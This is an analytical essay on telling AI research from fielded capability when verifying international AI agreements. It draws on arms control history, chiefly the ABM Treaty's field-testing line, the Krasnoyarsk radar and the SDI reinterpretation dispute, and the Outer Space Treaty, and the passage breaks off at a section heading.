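# Telling research from fielded capability in verifying international AI agreements

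## What is being told apart, and why agreements need the line

An agreement to limit a dangerous technology may forbid states to study it, test it, build it in quantity, or place it with their armed forces, or it may forbid only its use in war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control broadly enough to cover all of these limits, and past treaties have applied them at different stages. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep states away from the technology behind nuclear weapons. The bans on anti-personnel land mines and cluster munitions prohibit making and stockpiling these weapons but do not restrict the underlying technology. New START let the United States and Russia have long-range nuclear weapons but capped the number. Other agreements regulate only how armies use a weapon in battle.

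It is hard to choose the point at which an agreement should restrict artificial intelligence (AI), because the same research serves medicine, commerce and war. A government might accept limits on the use of AI systems but refuse limits on what its scientists may find out. An agreement that restricted deployment but not research would suit such a government, provided that the other parties could tell the two apart from outside.

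### From research to use

Research is work to gain knowledge or try out ideas, before anyone builds a system for use outside the laboratory. Development turns the ideas into a particular design. Testing checks whether the system works, and field testing does this outside the laboratory, where others may observe it. Production makes the finished system in quantity. Deployment puts it where its owner can use it for its purpose. A capability is fielded if its owner can use it now, whether or not the owner has announced it.

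An AI model consists of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them so that the model performs better. Inference is running the trained model to produce outputs. Training and inference both take compute, meaning processing power, which comes mainly from specialised chips.

| Stage | A long-range missile | A large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Studies of fuels, engines and guidance | Small experiments with model designs and data |
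| Development | Engineers design and build a prototype | The developer trains the model |
| Testing | Flights from a test range | Trials of the model's abilities, mostly on the developer's own computers |
| Production | A factory builds each missile | Someone copies the weights |
| Deployment | Crews install missiles in silos or on mobile launchers | Copies run on chips and do real work |
| Use | Launch | No separate act: running the model is using it |

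The parallel fails at production, because every additional missile needs its own engine, airframe and time in the factory. The owner of a trained model can copy it and run the copies as soon as compute is available. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Train once, deploy many* that this gives AI increasing returns, meaning that doubling the compute more than doubles the output, because the extra compute goes into making models more efficient as well as running more copies.

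*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), a calculation for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many human workers GPT-5 could match. It puts OpenAI's hardware for running models at the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips, and GPT-5's output at some 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. At the speed of human thought, a worker gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. If the comparison instead uses the tokens GPT-5 needs for software tasks that take a person an hour, the figure falls to between 2.4 and 24 million. The combined estimate is 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do at all. The interval is too wide to be a good basis for economic forecasts, but even its lower end implies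 that a developer that already had the chips could field a very large workforce soon after training ended.

The stages also follow one another less neatly for a model than for a missile. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring as separate stages at which developers can add safeguards. But according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the next edition, capability improvements increasingly come from "post-training", the refinement of a model for specific tasks after its main training. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that letting a reasoning model compute for longer during inference can give it new capabilities without a new training run. A developer could therefore strengthen a model well after an inspector had certified that development was over.

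### Seeing the change from outside

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps to an agreement. Some of that evidence comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors that observe another state without entering its territory. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found ten clauses that forbid interference with such means, all in treaties between two parties. Other evidence has to be gathered by people on site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate.

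Verifiers need a marker, an observable sign that an activity has passed from one stage to the next. A marker's value depends on breakout time, the time a party needs to go from compliance to having the forbidden capability. Battleships between the world wars were unusually easy to verify. As Coe and Vaynman (2019) recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, these ships were massive, were usually built in the open and took years to finish. A spy or a newspaper could report the construction long before the ship could fight, and the Washington and London naval treaties had no inspectors.

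Few technologies make verification this easy. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain much of the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. It depends on the physical object, how far the military and civilian development paths overlap, where and how the owner deploys the technology, and how fast the owner could convert one kind into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much an inspector would learn about matters outside the agreement.

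Long-range rockets show that weapons can become easier to tell apart from peaceful technology. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and military missiles then shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States asked for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the military missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and agreements followed. Daley contrasts the silo with a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a plant full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons.

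Across twenty-four weapon technologies, Vaynman and Volpe found the fewest obstacles to agreement where a technology was both easy to distinguish and confined to a few roles, as silo-based missiles were. Warships are easy to recognise, but navies and merchants use ships for many purposes, so states relied on their own intelligence to check compliance with naval limits. Nuclear fuel plants look much the same whether they serve electricity or bombs, but they are separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, and governments accepted intrusive inspection of them. Cyber weapons and drones are hard to distinguish and widely used. States have reached almost no agreements on such technologies, which Vaynman and Volpe place in a "dead zone".

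In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the same two scholars also put AI in the dead zone. They reason that checking a large model would probably require its owner to disclose algorithms, training data and plans for its use. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think that, with serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years. One such scheme would combine special-purpose verification hardware with a jointly verified data centre that processes evidence without revealing it. The two assessments differ mainly over whether evidence of compliance can be shared without exposing the secrets around it. Daley regards separating the two as the central design problem, and calls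 it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state.

The line between research and deployment also differs from the line between civilian and military use. A company's research model and its commercial product may both be civilian, and an army's experiment and its fielded system are both military. Even if it were impossible to tell civilian AI from military AI, some signs, such as the number of chips in use, might still help tell research from deployment. Vaynman and Volpe cite work by Alan Hickey on how distinguishability varies between the development and deployment of large models.

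### Access that reassures and exposes

If inspection costs so little compared with an arms race, states ought to agree to it far more often than they do. Coe and Vaynman explain their reluctance with a formal model. State B could arm in secret, and state A watches it. In each period B's effort succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes obvious to everyone. If the effort fails, A detects it with probability τ. A deal without inspections is possible only if

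δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success multiplied by the gain from new arms, W − V, minus the cost of arming, k. Here W is the value of a conflict to a newly armed B, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left-hand side is B's expected loss, which is the chance that the cheating is detected multiplied by S, the surplus the deal creates, which A can use to reward compliance. The factor δ discounts the future. A short breakout time corresponds to a high λ, and a clear marker corresponds to a high τ. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the faster and more surely a state could arm, the more closely others must watch it.

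Inspections raise τ, but they may also reveal to A where B is weak. A therefore needs enough access to keep B from cheating, but not so much that A would do better to exploit what it had learned than to honour the deal. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no deal will work. In the model, if inspections exposed nothing of military value, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

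Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest example. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but proving it would have meant opening Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. The palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and Saddam lived in them. The office both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was covertly helping his opponents to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had no reason beyond Saddam's safety to refuse the most intrusive inspections. That seems too strong, since by their own account Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, which is also a reason to resist permanent monitoring.

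Inspectors' access can be partial. For the intermediate-range missile treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor for a single factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

The stage an agreement covers also affects the bargain, and a later stage is not always easier to check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the fissile material for nuclear bombs with one on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes a few large plants. Weaponisation is a small activity that could be disguised as conventional explosives testing at many military bases, so checking a ban on it would take more intrusive inspections.

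### The case for restricting deployment

Most of the harm that people fear from a weapon comes from its use, and states have often been content to regulate that. Lamberth and Scharre note that the European powers signed agreements between 1868 and 1936 on exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and air-delivered weapons, and that none of these tried to restrict chemistry or the internal combustion engine. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their production. Vaynman and Volpe see this as a way to avoid the problem of detection, because use on a battlefield is observable. However, the evidence of a violation then appears only when the harm occurs. For AI, Shaw, Herzog and Potter write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that decisions about whether and how to release advanced models can directly affect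 the risks from weapons of mass destruction. That gives negotiators a reason to look at the moment of release.

Limits on research would also block a great deal of work that people want to keep. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. A rule that shut down the cluster would therefore also stop the medical work done on it.

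Scale also matters, because millions of digital workers need hundreds of thousands of chips, which need buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI already tracks AI data centres from outside through satellite images and permit records. These sources show that a data centre exists and roughly how much power it has, but not what its computers are doing. Distinguishing training from inference is itself a difficult problem.

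### The case against

Knowledge remains after deployment is banned. Iraq still had the people who could rebuild its weapons programmes after the programmes had gone, which was one reason American officials remained concerned. Permitted AI research may leave behind a working model as well as expertise. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an owner could update a system's software after inspectors had approved it and left, which is far quicker than building another missile. Model weights can also leak, as those of Meta's language model LLaMA did onto the website 4chan despite the company's attempts to limit access.

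Breakout could then take very little time. Between the world wars, the great powers gave up on limiting air forces partly because factories that made commercial aircraft could soon produce military ones. A laboratory with a trained model and idle chips has less to convert than those factories did. Daley warns that a regime which detects a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Under an agreement that covered only deployment, verification would begin even later.

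An unreleased model can also do work for its developer. Denain and colleagues raise the possibility of a company concentrating its digital workers on AI research itself. They estimate 7 million such workers, compared with perhaps 10,000 employees at the leading laboratories. The company would have a fielded capability even with no outside customers. This work would also be research in the ordinary sense, so an agreement that left research unrestricted would have to settle whether it was exempt.

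Visibility can also be a reason to focus on training instead of deployment. Training a large model takes a great deal of compute in one effort, while running one copy takes much less, and Lamberth and Scharre conclude that training is the most effective point at which to control access through compute. This resembles the reasoning about fissile material, with training as the large plant and copying as the small workshop. There is still a case for watching deployment, because a million copies are much easier to notice than one. How well that works depends largely on how many copies it takes to do the damage. Mass use would give an outsider something large to look for, but if a handful of copies could help an attacker make a pathogen or break into a power grid, a ban on deployment might leave almost nothing to observe.

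### Four questions for every case

Neither argument can be settled in general, since warships, fermenters and language models offer such different things to look at. Four questions allow a comparison between agreements on older weapons and proposals for AI:

- Where did the parties draw the line between what they allowed and what they forbade?
- What marked the crossing, and could a permitted activity produce the same sign?
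- Who could see the marker: any state with a satellite, only an inspector on the site, or only the owner?
- How long before a usable capability did the marker appear, and was that long enough for anyone to respond?

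## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: a ban that began at field testing

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which lasted thirty years, limited the weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could build to shoot down each other's long-range nuclear missiles. It banned field testing and deployment of one group of these weapons but did not restrict research on them. Some governments might want a similar line for AI.

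The two governments limited defences because defences gave each a reason to build more missiles. A country that expected to lose missiles to interceptors could add warheads until enough got through. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told Congress in June 1972 that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems", according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. There was already some evidence for this, since the early Soviet defences of the 1960s had contributed to the American decision to put several warheads on one missile.

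### What the treaty limited

In 1972, an ABM system consisted of interceptor missiles, their launchers, and radars that tracked incoming warheads and guided the interceptors. The treaty let each country deploy such a system at two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, each site could have up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, while the United States dismantled its site in North Dakota because the limited protection was not worth the running costs.

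Article V, in the text held by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, committed each party not to "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile equipment on land. Satellites can count fixed launchers because they stay in place, but mobile launchers need little site preparation, so a country with a stock of them could spread them across its territory quickly. Weapons in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. The negotiators therefore banned these systems at an earlier stage than fixed ones.

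| Type of system | Research | Field testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on land, with interceptors, launchers and radars | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Allowed within the limits |
| Fixed on land, with new technology such as lasers | Allowed | Allowed at agreed test ranges | Forbidden unless the parties amended the treaty |
| Mobile or in space, with interceptors, launchers or radars | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
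| Mobile or in space, with new technology | Allowed | In dispute from 1985 | Forbidden |

Without a separate limit on test ranges, a country could have built a working defence and called it a test. The treaty allowed each party no more than 15 ABM launchers at its ranges. According to the State Department (1972), the American ranges were at White Sands in New Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet range was near Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Neither side could add a range without the other's agreement.

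### Where development began

The treaty did not restrict research, and it defined neither "research" nor "develop". This left unclear whether the ban on development covered laboratory work, since engineers do much of what they call development at a laboratory bench. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1972 that the ban would start when field testing began on a prototype or a "breadboard model" (a rough working assembly of a device's parts). Everything before that point was allowed, including laboratory tests.

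Smith said that verification was an important reason for choosing this point, since the early stages of development would be hard to check from outside. The treaty had no inspectors. Each side relied on its own national technical means, mainly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other side's means or deliberately conceal things from them. Satellites could detect test ranges but not indoor laser research. In May 1972, the Soviet delegation stated that national means were enough to identify existing test ranges, according to a record kept by the Federation of American Scientists.

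Smith also told the senators that the Soviet delegation understood the word in the same way. But the two sides never wrote the definition into an agreed document, and the Russian text used a verb closer to "create" than to "develop". These ambiguities did not matter as long as neither country had much that was ready to leave the laboratory, but they would matter in the 1980s.

In one early dispute, drawing the line at field testing worked as the negotiators had hoped. In the 1970s American intelligence saw the Soviet Union operating air-defence radars at Sary Shagan during missile tests. The treaty allowed air defences but forbade testing them "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles or targets that flew like them. Since the United States had seen the activity, the two sides disagreed only about what it meant under the treaty. The United States raised the matter in the Standing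 Consultative Commission, a private forum that the treaty had set up for such questions. The Soviet Union soon stopped the activity, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on a definition of the phrase.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many warheads at once, were another marker. A nationwide defence of the 1972 kind would have needed them, and they take years to build and are too big to hide. But countries also need them to warn of an attack and to track satellites, so the negotiators could not ban them outright and instead used location to tell the purposes apart. A new early-warning radar had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where it would be of little use for guiding interceptors over the interior.

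The parties also agreed not to build phased-array radars with a "potential" above three million, except for listed purposes. A radar's potential was its average power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. A radar that sent out an average of 30,000 watts through an antenna of 100 square metres would be exactly at the limit.

In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was about 740 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. American officials pointed out that it closely resembled the Soviet early-warning radars and filled a gap in their coverage. When a group from the US Congress visited in 1987, the buildings were still empty shells. In September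 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, and a month later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty.

As a marker, the building gave years of warning, but the radar's purpose is less clear. Its design frequency was around 150 megahertz, less than a tenth that of modern radars for guiding interceptors, and nuclear explosions overhead would have blinded it. The visitors found ordinary windows and no protection against blast. The CIA reportedly judged the radar poorly designed for missile defence. The most likely explanation is that Soviet planners wanted to save money, because covering the same gap legally would have taken one or two radars in remote north-eastern Siberia. The United States had found a real breach of the treaty, but probably not the start of a nationwide defence.

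Six years passed between the radar's discovery and the Soviet Union's admission. That delay was tolerable only because the radar was so far from working. The Soviet Union began upgrading its single permitted site at Moscow, with 100 interceptors, in 1978 and took about a decade, so a defence of the whole country would have taken longer and left even more time to argue. If a marker had appeared only a few weeks before the capability, the parties would have needed a much faster way to settle what it meant.

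### Two readings of the same article

In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, particle beams and interceptor rockets, many of them for use in orbit. De Tar (1988) recounts in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* that the administration presented SDI as research that would let later presidents and Congresses decide whether to go further. The treaty allowed research but did not seem to allow the next step, testing the weapons in space.

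On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of defences based on "new physical concepts". American allies and members of Congress objected. Eight days later the secretary of state, George Shultz, called the new reading "fully justified" but said the point was moot because SDI would keep to the stricter reading.

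Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, lists what supporters of the narrow and broad readings of the treaty both accepted. Research was allowed, but nobody could test interceptor missiles in space or deploy a system that used new technology. The two sides disagreed about whether a country could develop and test mobile or space-based systems that used new technology, such as an orbiting laser. The narrow reading, also called the traditional one, was that Article V forbade this. The broad reading was that Article V covered only interceptors, launchers and radars, so the ban on newer technology would have begun at deployment instead of field testing.

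Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, based his case for the broad reading first on Article II, which defines an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer took the list as part of the definition, so that a system without those components was not an ABM system. Harbour replies that a participle after a comma adds information without narrowing the noun. In "Tom ate the pies, throwing away their crusts", the participle describes what Tom did, not which pies he ate. And if the list was meant to be complete, the word "currently" had no purpose.

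Sofaer's next argument was better. It relied on Agreed Statement D, an accompanying text in which the parties promised to discuss limits on ABM systems that used "other physical principles" if such systems were "created in the future". Sofaer reasoned that if the parties expected countries to create these systems, the treaty could not have banned their development. He added that the statement would be redundant if Article III already banned their deployment. Defenders of the narrow reading replied that Statement D was about new systems fixed on land, which countries could lawfully create. The statement also was not redundant, because it established that a new device counted as a component if it could substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. It called the new devices "ABM systems", which is hard to reconcile with Sofaer's view of Article II.

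Both sides then turned to the records of the negotiations. Sofaer held that Soviet negotiators had refused to limit technologies that nobody could yet describe, but their objections concerned a ban on deploying such systems at fixed sites. In September 1971 the American negotiator Sidney Graybeal asked his counterpart, Viktor Karpov, whether the wording on mobile systems covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. Sofaer suggested that Karpov might have meant better missiles and radars. That is possible, though "any type" would be an odd way to say so. Three months later the Soviet delegation accepted the word "currently" and told the Americans that some of its own members had strongly objected, which suggests that the word changed what the treaty meant.

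The two governments' conduct after 1972 was also evidence against Sofaer's reading. The American government gave the narrow reading in its reports to Congress every year from 1978 to 1984. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, set it out in *Pravda* in June 1985, four months before McFarlane's announcement. Asked about lasers in the Senate hearings of 1972, the secretary of defence, Melvin Laird, had said that the treaty banned space-based systems but did not restrict lasers fixed on land. Sofaer at first claimed that the Senate record supported him, then withdrew the claim and argued that a president was not bound by most of what officials had told the Senate. The Senate rejected this argument in 1988 in a condition attached to its approval of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Congress had refused since 1987 to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading.

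The practical case for the broad reading was stronger than the legal one. *Weighing the Evidence*, from the Heritage Foundation, argued that some important SDI projects needed long planning, which could start only if the government adopted the broad reading. In *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, remarks introducing draft findings by the minority staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee warned that the narrow reading would make SDI "an endless, wasteful research program" and eventually end it. But the physicist Ashton Carter, who had studied SDI's test plans for the government, concluded that the programme could address all the scientific questions then known to bear on feasibility without breaking the narrow reading. The warning and Carter's conclusion could both be right. Scientists can learn a great deal without field tests, but a ban on testing could still weaken the research it permits,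 because legislators may tire of funding work that can never lead to a weapon.

### Less than a component

The ban applied only to "systems or components", which gave engineers another way around it. In 1972 the State Department had told the president that countries could use other devices as "adjuncts" to an ABM system, as long as these could not substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. A telescope that helped a radar was therefore an adjunct, but if it could do the radar's job it was a component, and the treaty banned testing it on an aircraft or in orbit.

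The Defense Department sorted its permitted work into three categories. The first was laboratory research. The second was field tests of devices that the department did not consider components, either because they were adjuncts or only parts of a component (subcomponents), or because they performed too poorly. The third was tests of fixed, land-based systems at agreed ranges. Most of the disputes were about the second category.

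The Airborne Optical Adjunct was an infrared telescope on a converted Boeing 767. Early descriptions said it would find warheads at long range, track them and pass the tracks to a radar on the ground, nearly the same job as the long-range radar in the old American ABM system. After critics questioned whether this was legal, officials told Congress in 1988 that the telescope could not continuously track an uncooperative target. A year later, a government fact sheet said that an upgrade would add this ability.

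Zenith Star, a laser planned for testing in orbit, was harder to defend. Its designers expected that it could destroy missiles hundreds of kilometres away. The department argued that it was not a weapon against missiles, because it turned too slowly and its batteries lasted half an hour and then needed a day to recharge. It also argued that the tests would not count as "ABM mode", because the target rockets would be accelerating downwards instead of upwards. Some of this may have been true, but Soviet satellites could not have verified the limits of the batteries.

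Another plan relied on the meaning of "space-based". Brilliant Pebbles were small interceptors designed to wait in orbit. The department intended to test them without putting them in orbit, by launching them from Kwajalein and having them hit their targets while falling back to Earth. The launch, at least, seems to have been within the letter of the treaty, but the test would have given the United States much of the experience that the ban on space-based testing was meant to prevent.

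Experiments in space could avoid all of these difficulties, so the field-testing line never confined research to laboratories on the ground. In February 1988 the Delta 181 mission released fourteen objects, including model warheads and decoys, and studied them with infrared, optical and ultraviolet sensors, lasers and radar. It intercepted nothing, and nothing on board could have served as part of a missile defence.

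Brent Scowcroft, later President Bush's national security adviser, proposed a simpler standard in 1988. He suggested that before running a test, the United States should ask whether it would object if it saw the Soviet Union do the same. This standard has the advantage of depending on what the other side can see. The Defense Department's judgements depended on turning rates and battery life, which only the system's owner knew, and the department made them in secret, without consulting the Soviet Union.

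### "Laboratory" at Reykjavik

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on very large cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986. Gorbachev's condition was that both countries stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and, during that time, test the space-based elements of missile defences only in laboratories. Reagan would accept the ten years but not the laboratory restriction. He offered to keep to the research, development and testing that the treaty permitted, which on his administration's reading included testing lasers in orbit. The meeting ended without an agreement.

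Gorbachev could claim to be asking for little new. Smith had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban began when a device left the laboratory, and the Soviet wording would have put this in writing and ruled out the broad reading. Gorbachev had drawn a similar distinction in a 1985 interview with *Time* magazine, saying that fundamental research could continue, but that building models and testing them in the field was different, and that satellites could detect it.

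The Americans replied that Gorbachev was asking for more than the treaty required, even on the narrow reading. Smith's definition depended on what was tested as well as where, since it applied to prototypes and breadboard models of components. A country could therefore test a sensor in space if it was less than a component, as the United States did with Delta 181. A strict rule confining tests to laboratories might have banned that too.

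Both arguments had some merit. A rule about where tests take place is easier to verify, because outsiders can more easily see whether a test is in orbit than judge whether the object being tested is a component. But such a rule also forbids more harmless work. The word "laboratory" was also less clear than it sounded. By 1987 Soviet officials were willing to count institutes, factories and test ranges on the ground as laboratories, which suggests that their real concern had been space. The two leaders had nevertheless left Reykjavik without agreeing on the word, and for nearly three more years the Soviet Union refused to complete a treaty on strategic weapons unless the United States accepted the narrow reading.

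### Numbers in place of words

The parties might have avoided some of these arguments if they had agreed on measurable limits. The treaty already had one for radars, and several people proposed others in the later 1980s. In 1987 the Soviet Union suggested a list of devices, with performance limits above which neither country could put them into space, but the Reagan administration did not want to negotiate such a list.

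For lasers, the obvious measure was brightness, which is how much power the laser can put into a narrow cone. For a perfect beam it is roughly

B ≈ P(D/λ)²

where P is the power, D the diameter of the mirror and λ the wavelength. Zenith Star was to have a power of about 2 million watts and a mirror 4 metres across, and this type of laser works at a wavelength of about 2.7 millionths of a metre. The formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts per steradian (a unit for the width of the cone), and the design estimate was around 10¹⁸. Lasers for communication and other peaceful uses in space generally need only millionths or billionths of the brightness of an effective weapon. A limit could therefore sit far below the weapon and far above the peaceful uses, and some error in measuring it would not matter much.

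Rockets in space were a harder case, because their only plausible targets were missiles and satellites, and the treaty did not forbid countries to develop and test anti-satellite weapons. Some analysts proposed limiting tests of orbiting interceptors to one or two kilometres per second, below the five to ten that a useful missile defence would need. The objection was that engineers could perfect the homing device on a slow rocket and test a fast rocket separately. A more general worry was that a developer could run a powerful laser just under the limit during tests and turn it up later. One suggestion was to set a low limit, above which a country had to give notice and answer questions, and a much higher limit that it could not cross.

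The parties did eventually agree on numbers, though for a different problem. During the 1990s both the United States and Russia were developing defences against shorter-range missiles. The treaty permitted these, but Article VI forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles. On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine signed a set of agreements in New York to separate the two, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Agreements on ABM & START Treaties* (1997) reproduces. The First Agreed Statement cleared any land-, sea- or air-based system that met three conditions:

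- its interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second
- no target in its tests flew faster than 5 kilometres per second
- no target in its tests had a range of more than 3,500 kilometres

The Second Agreed Statement dealt with faster interceptors. It kept both limits on the targets but did not automatically treat these systems as compliant, so each country had to judge that for itself. It also banned space-based interceptors for use against shorter-range missiles.

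The two limits on targets go together because a missile has to fly faster to go further. If one ignores the air and the height at which the engine stops, the lowest speed that carries a missile a distance d over the Earth's surface is given by

v² = (2GM/R) × sin(d/2R) / (1 + sin(d/2R))

where R is the Earth's radius, GM its gravitational constant, and the angle d/2R is in radians. The answer is about 2.2 kilometres per second for a range of 500 kilometres, 5.2 for 3,500 and 7.2 for 10,000. The limits thus fell between the missiles that these defences were for and the intercontinental ones.

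Suppose a country tests an interceptor with a top speed of 2.9 kilometres per second against a target with a range of 3,000 kilometres and a speed of 4.9 kilometres per second. The test meets all three conditions, so the system is automatically allowed under the First Agreed Statement. If a better engine then raises the interceptor's top speed to 3.1 kilometres per second, the system is no longer automatically allowed, but it is not forbidden, and the country has to decide under the Second Agreed Statement whether the system complies. If the country instead fires the slower interceptor at a target with a range of 3,600 kilometres and a speed of 5.2 kilometres per second, the test falls outside both statements.

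Another state's radars could measure all of these speeds during a test, but not how the interceptor would perform against a faster target. A system that reliably hit targets at 4.9 kilometres per second might well hit some at 5.5, so the speed limits restricted what a country had demonstrated more than what it could do. The signatories tried to make up for this with openness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* include an agreement on confidence-building measures and a joint statement on annual exchanges of information about plans. President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate and they did not enter into force, so nobody found out how well the arrangement would work.

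### The American withdrawal

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave formal notice of withdrawal, as the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records. The treaty required six months' notice, so it ended for the United States in June 2002. Bush argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and hostile states with small arsenals, and he did not accuse Russia of secretly building its own defence.

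The line at field testing still restrained the United States near the treaty's end. In October 2001 the secretary of defence, Donald Rumsfeld, announced that his department had put off using a ship's radar to track a long-range target missile, because the test might have broken the treaty. The government disliked the treaty and was about to leave it, but still changed its test plans to comply. This suggests that the line was clear enough to restrain a reluctant party. The later withdrawal shows that a clear line cannot keep a party in an agreement it no longer wants.

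The first deployment after the treaty ended gives a rough idea of the breakout time. The United States began work on interceptor silos in Alaska in June 2002 and installed the first interceptor in July 2004. It needed those two years even though it had been able to field-test fixed, land-based interceptors throughout the life of the treaty. Nobody deployed interceptors in space during the following decade, although the ban on testing them had ended. Cost and technical difficulty, and not only the treaty, had probably been holding those weapons back.

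## The Outer Space Treaty: a ban on deployment alone

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 restricts weapons at a later stage than the ABM Treaty, whose ban on defences in space began at field testing. Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*, commits the parties "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". It also bans putting other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and installing any of these weapons on the Moon or stationing them elsewhere in space. It does not forbid research, development or production, so a state can build and store an orbital nuclear weapon without breaking Article IV until the weapon reaches orbit.

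The ban does not cover conventional weapons in orbit. Arthur Goldberg, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told the Senate in 1967 that a weapon of mass destruction was one with a "comparable capability of annihilation" to a nuclear weapon. JAXA's *Weapon of Mass Destruction*, a page from the Japanese space agency's guide to space law, reprints his testimony.

The Arms Control Association's *Outer Space Treaty* lists no compliance measures, only a duty to inform the United Nations and the public about activities in space. Article XII lets the parties visit each other's stations on the Moon, but nobody had a station there. No article lets them examine a satellite before launch or in orbit.

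### Why states accepted it

In early 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite, the United States proposed international verification of tests of space objects, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. By October 1963, when the UN General Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, the United States was ready to support the ban without verification. American officials believed that their tracking systems could detect launches and follow objects in orbit. Tracking could not show what an object carried, but finding out would have required opening American and Soviet payloads before launch, including secret reconnaissance satellites.

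Bombs in orbit also seemed to be poor weapons. In *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, McNamara (1967) explained why the Soviets were unlikely to try to keep them there. An orbiting bomb would give the Americans extra warning and be exposed to attack, and a single one would be "of no value". Its suitable targets were the roughly 40 American bomber bases, and destroying those would take a substantial number of warheads. A violation large enough to matter would have involved many launches, which tracking stations could count.

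The American military was less comfortable. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in March 1967 that the country needed "intensified" efforts to detect and verify nuclear weapons in orbit. *The Orbital Bombing System*, a text from later that year in the CIA's archive, quotes him as saying that the United States had to be able to deal with the threat "with or without a treaty". Wheeler evidently thought existing methods were inadequate. But his argument also made the lack of verification easier to accept, since the United States would need the same detectors and defences if it stayed out of the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 April, according to the FAS history of the treaty.

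### The fractional orbital bombardment system

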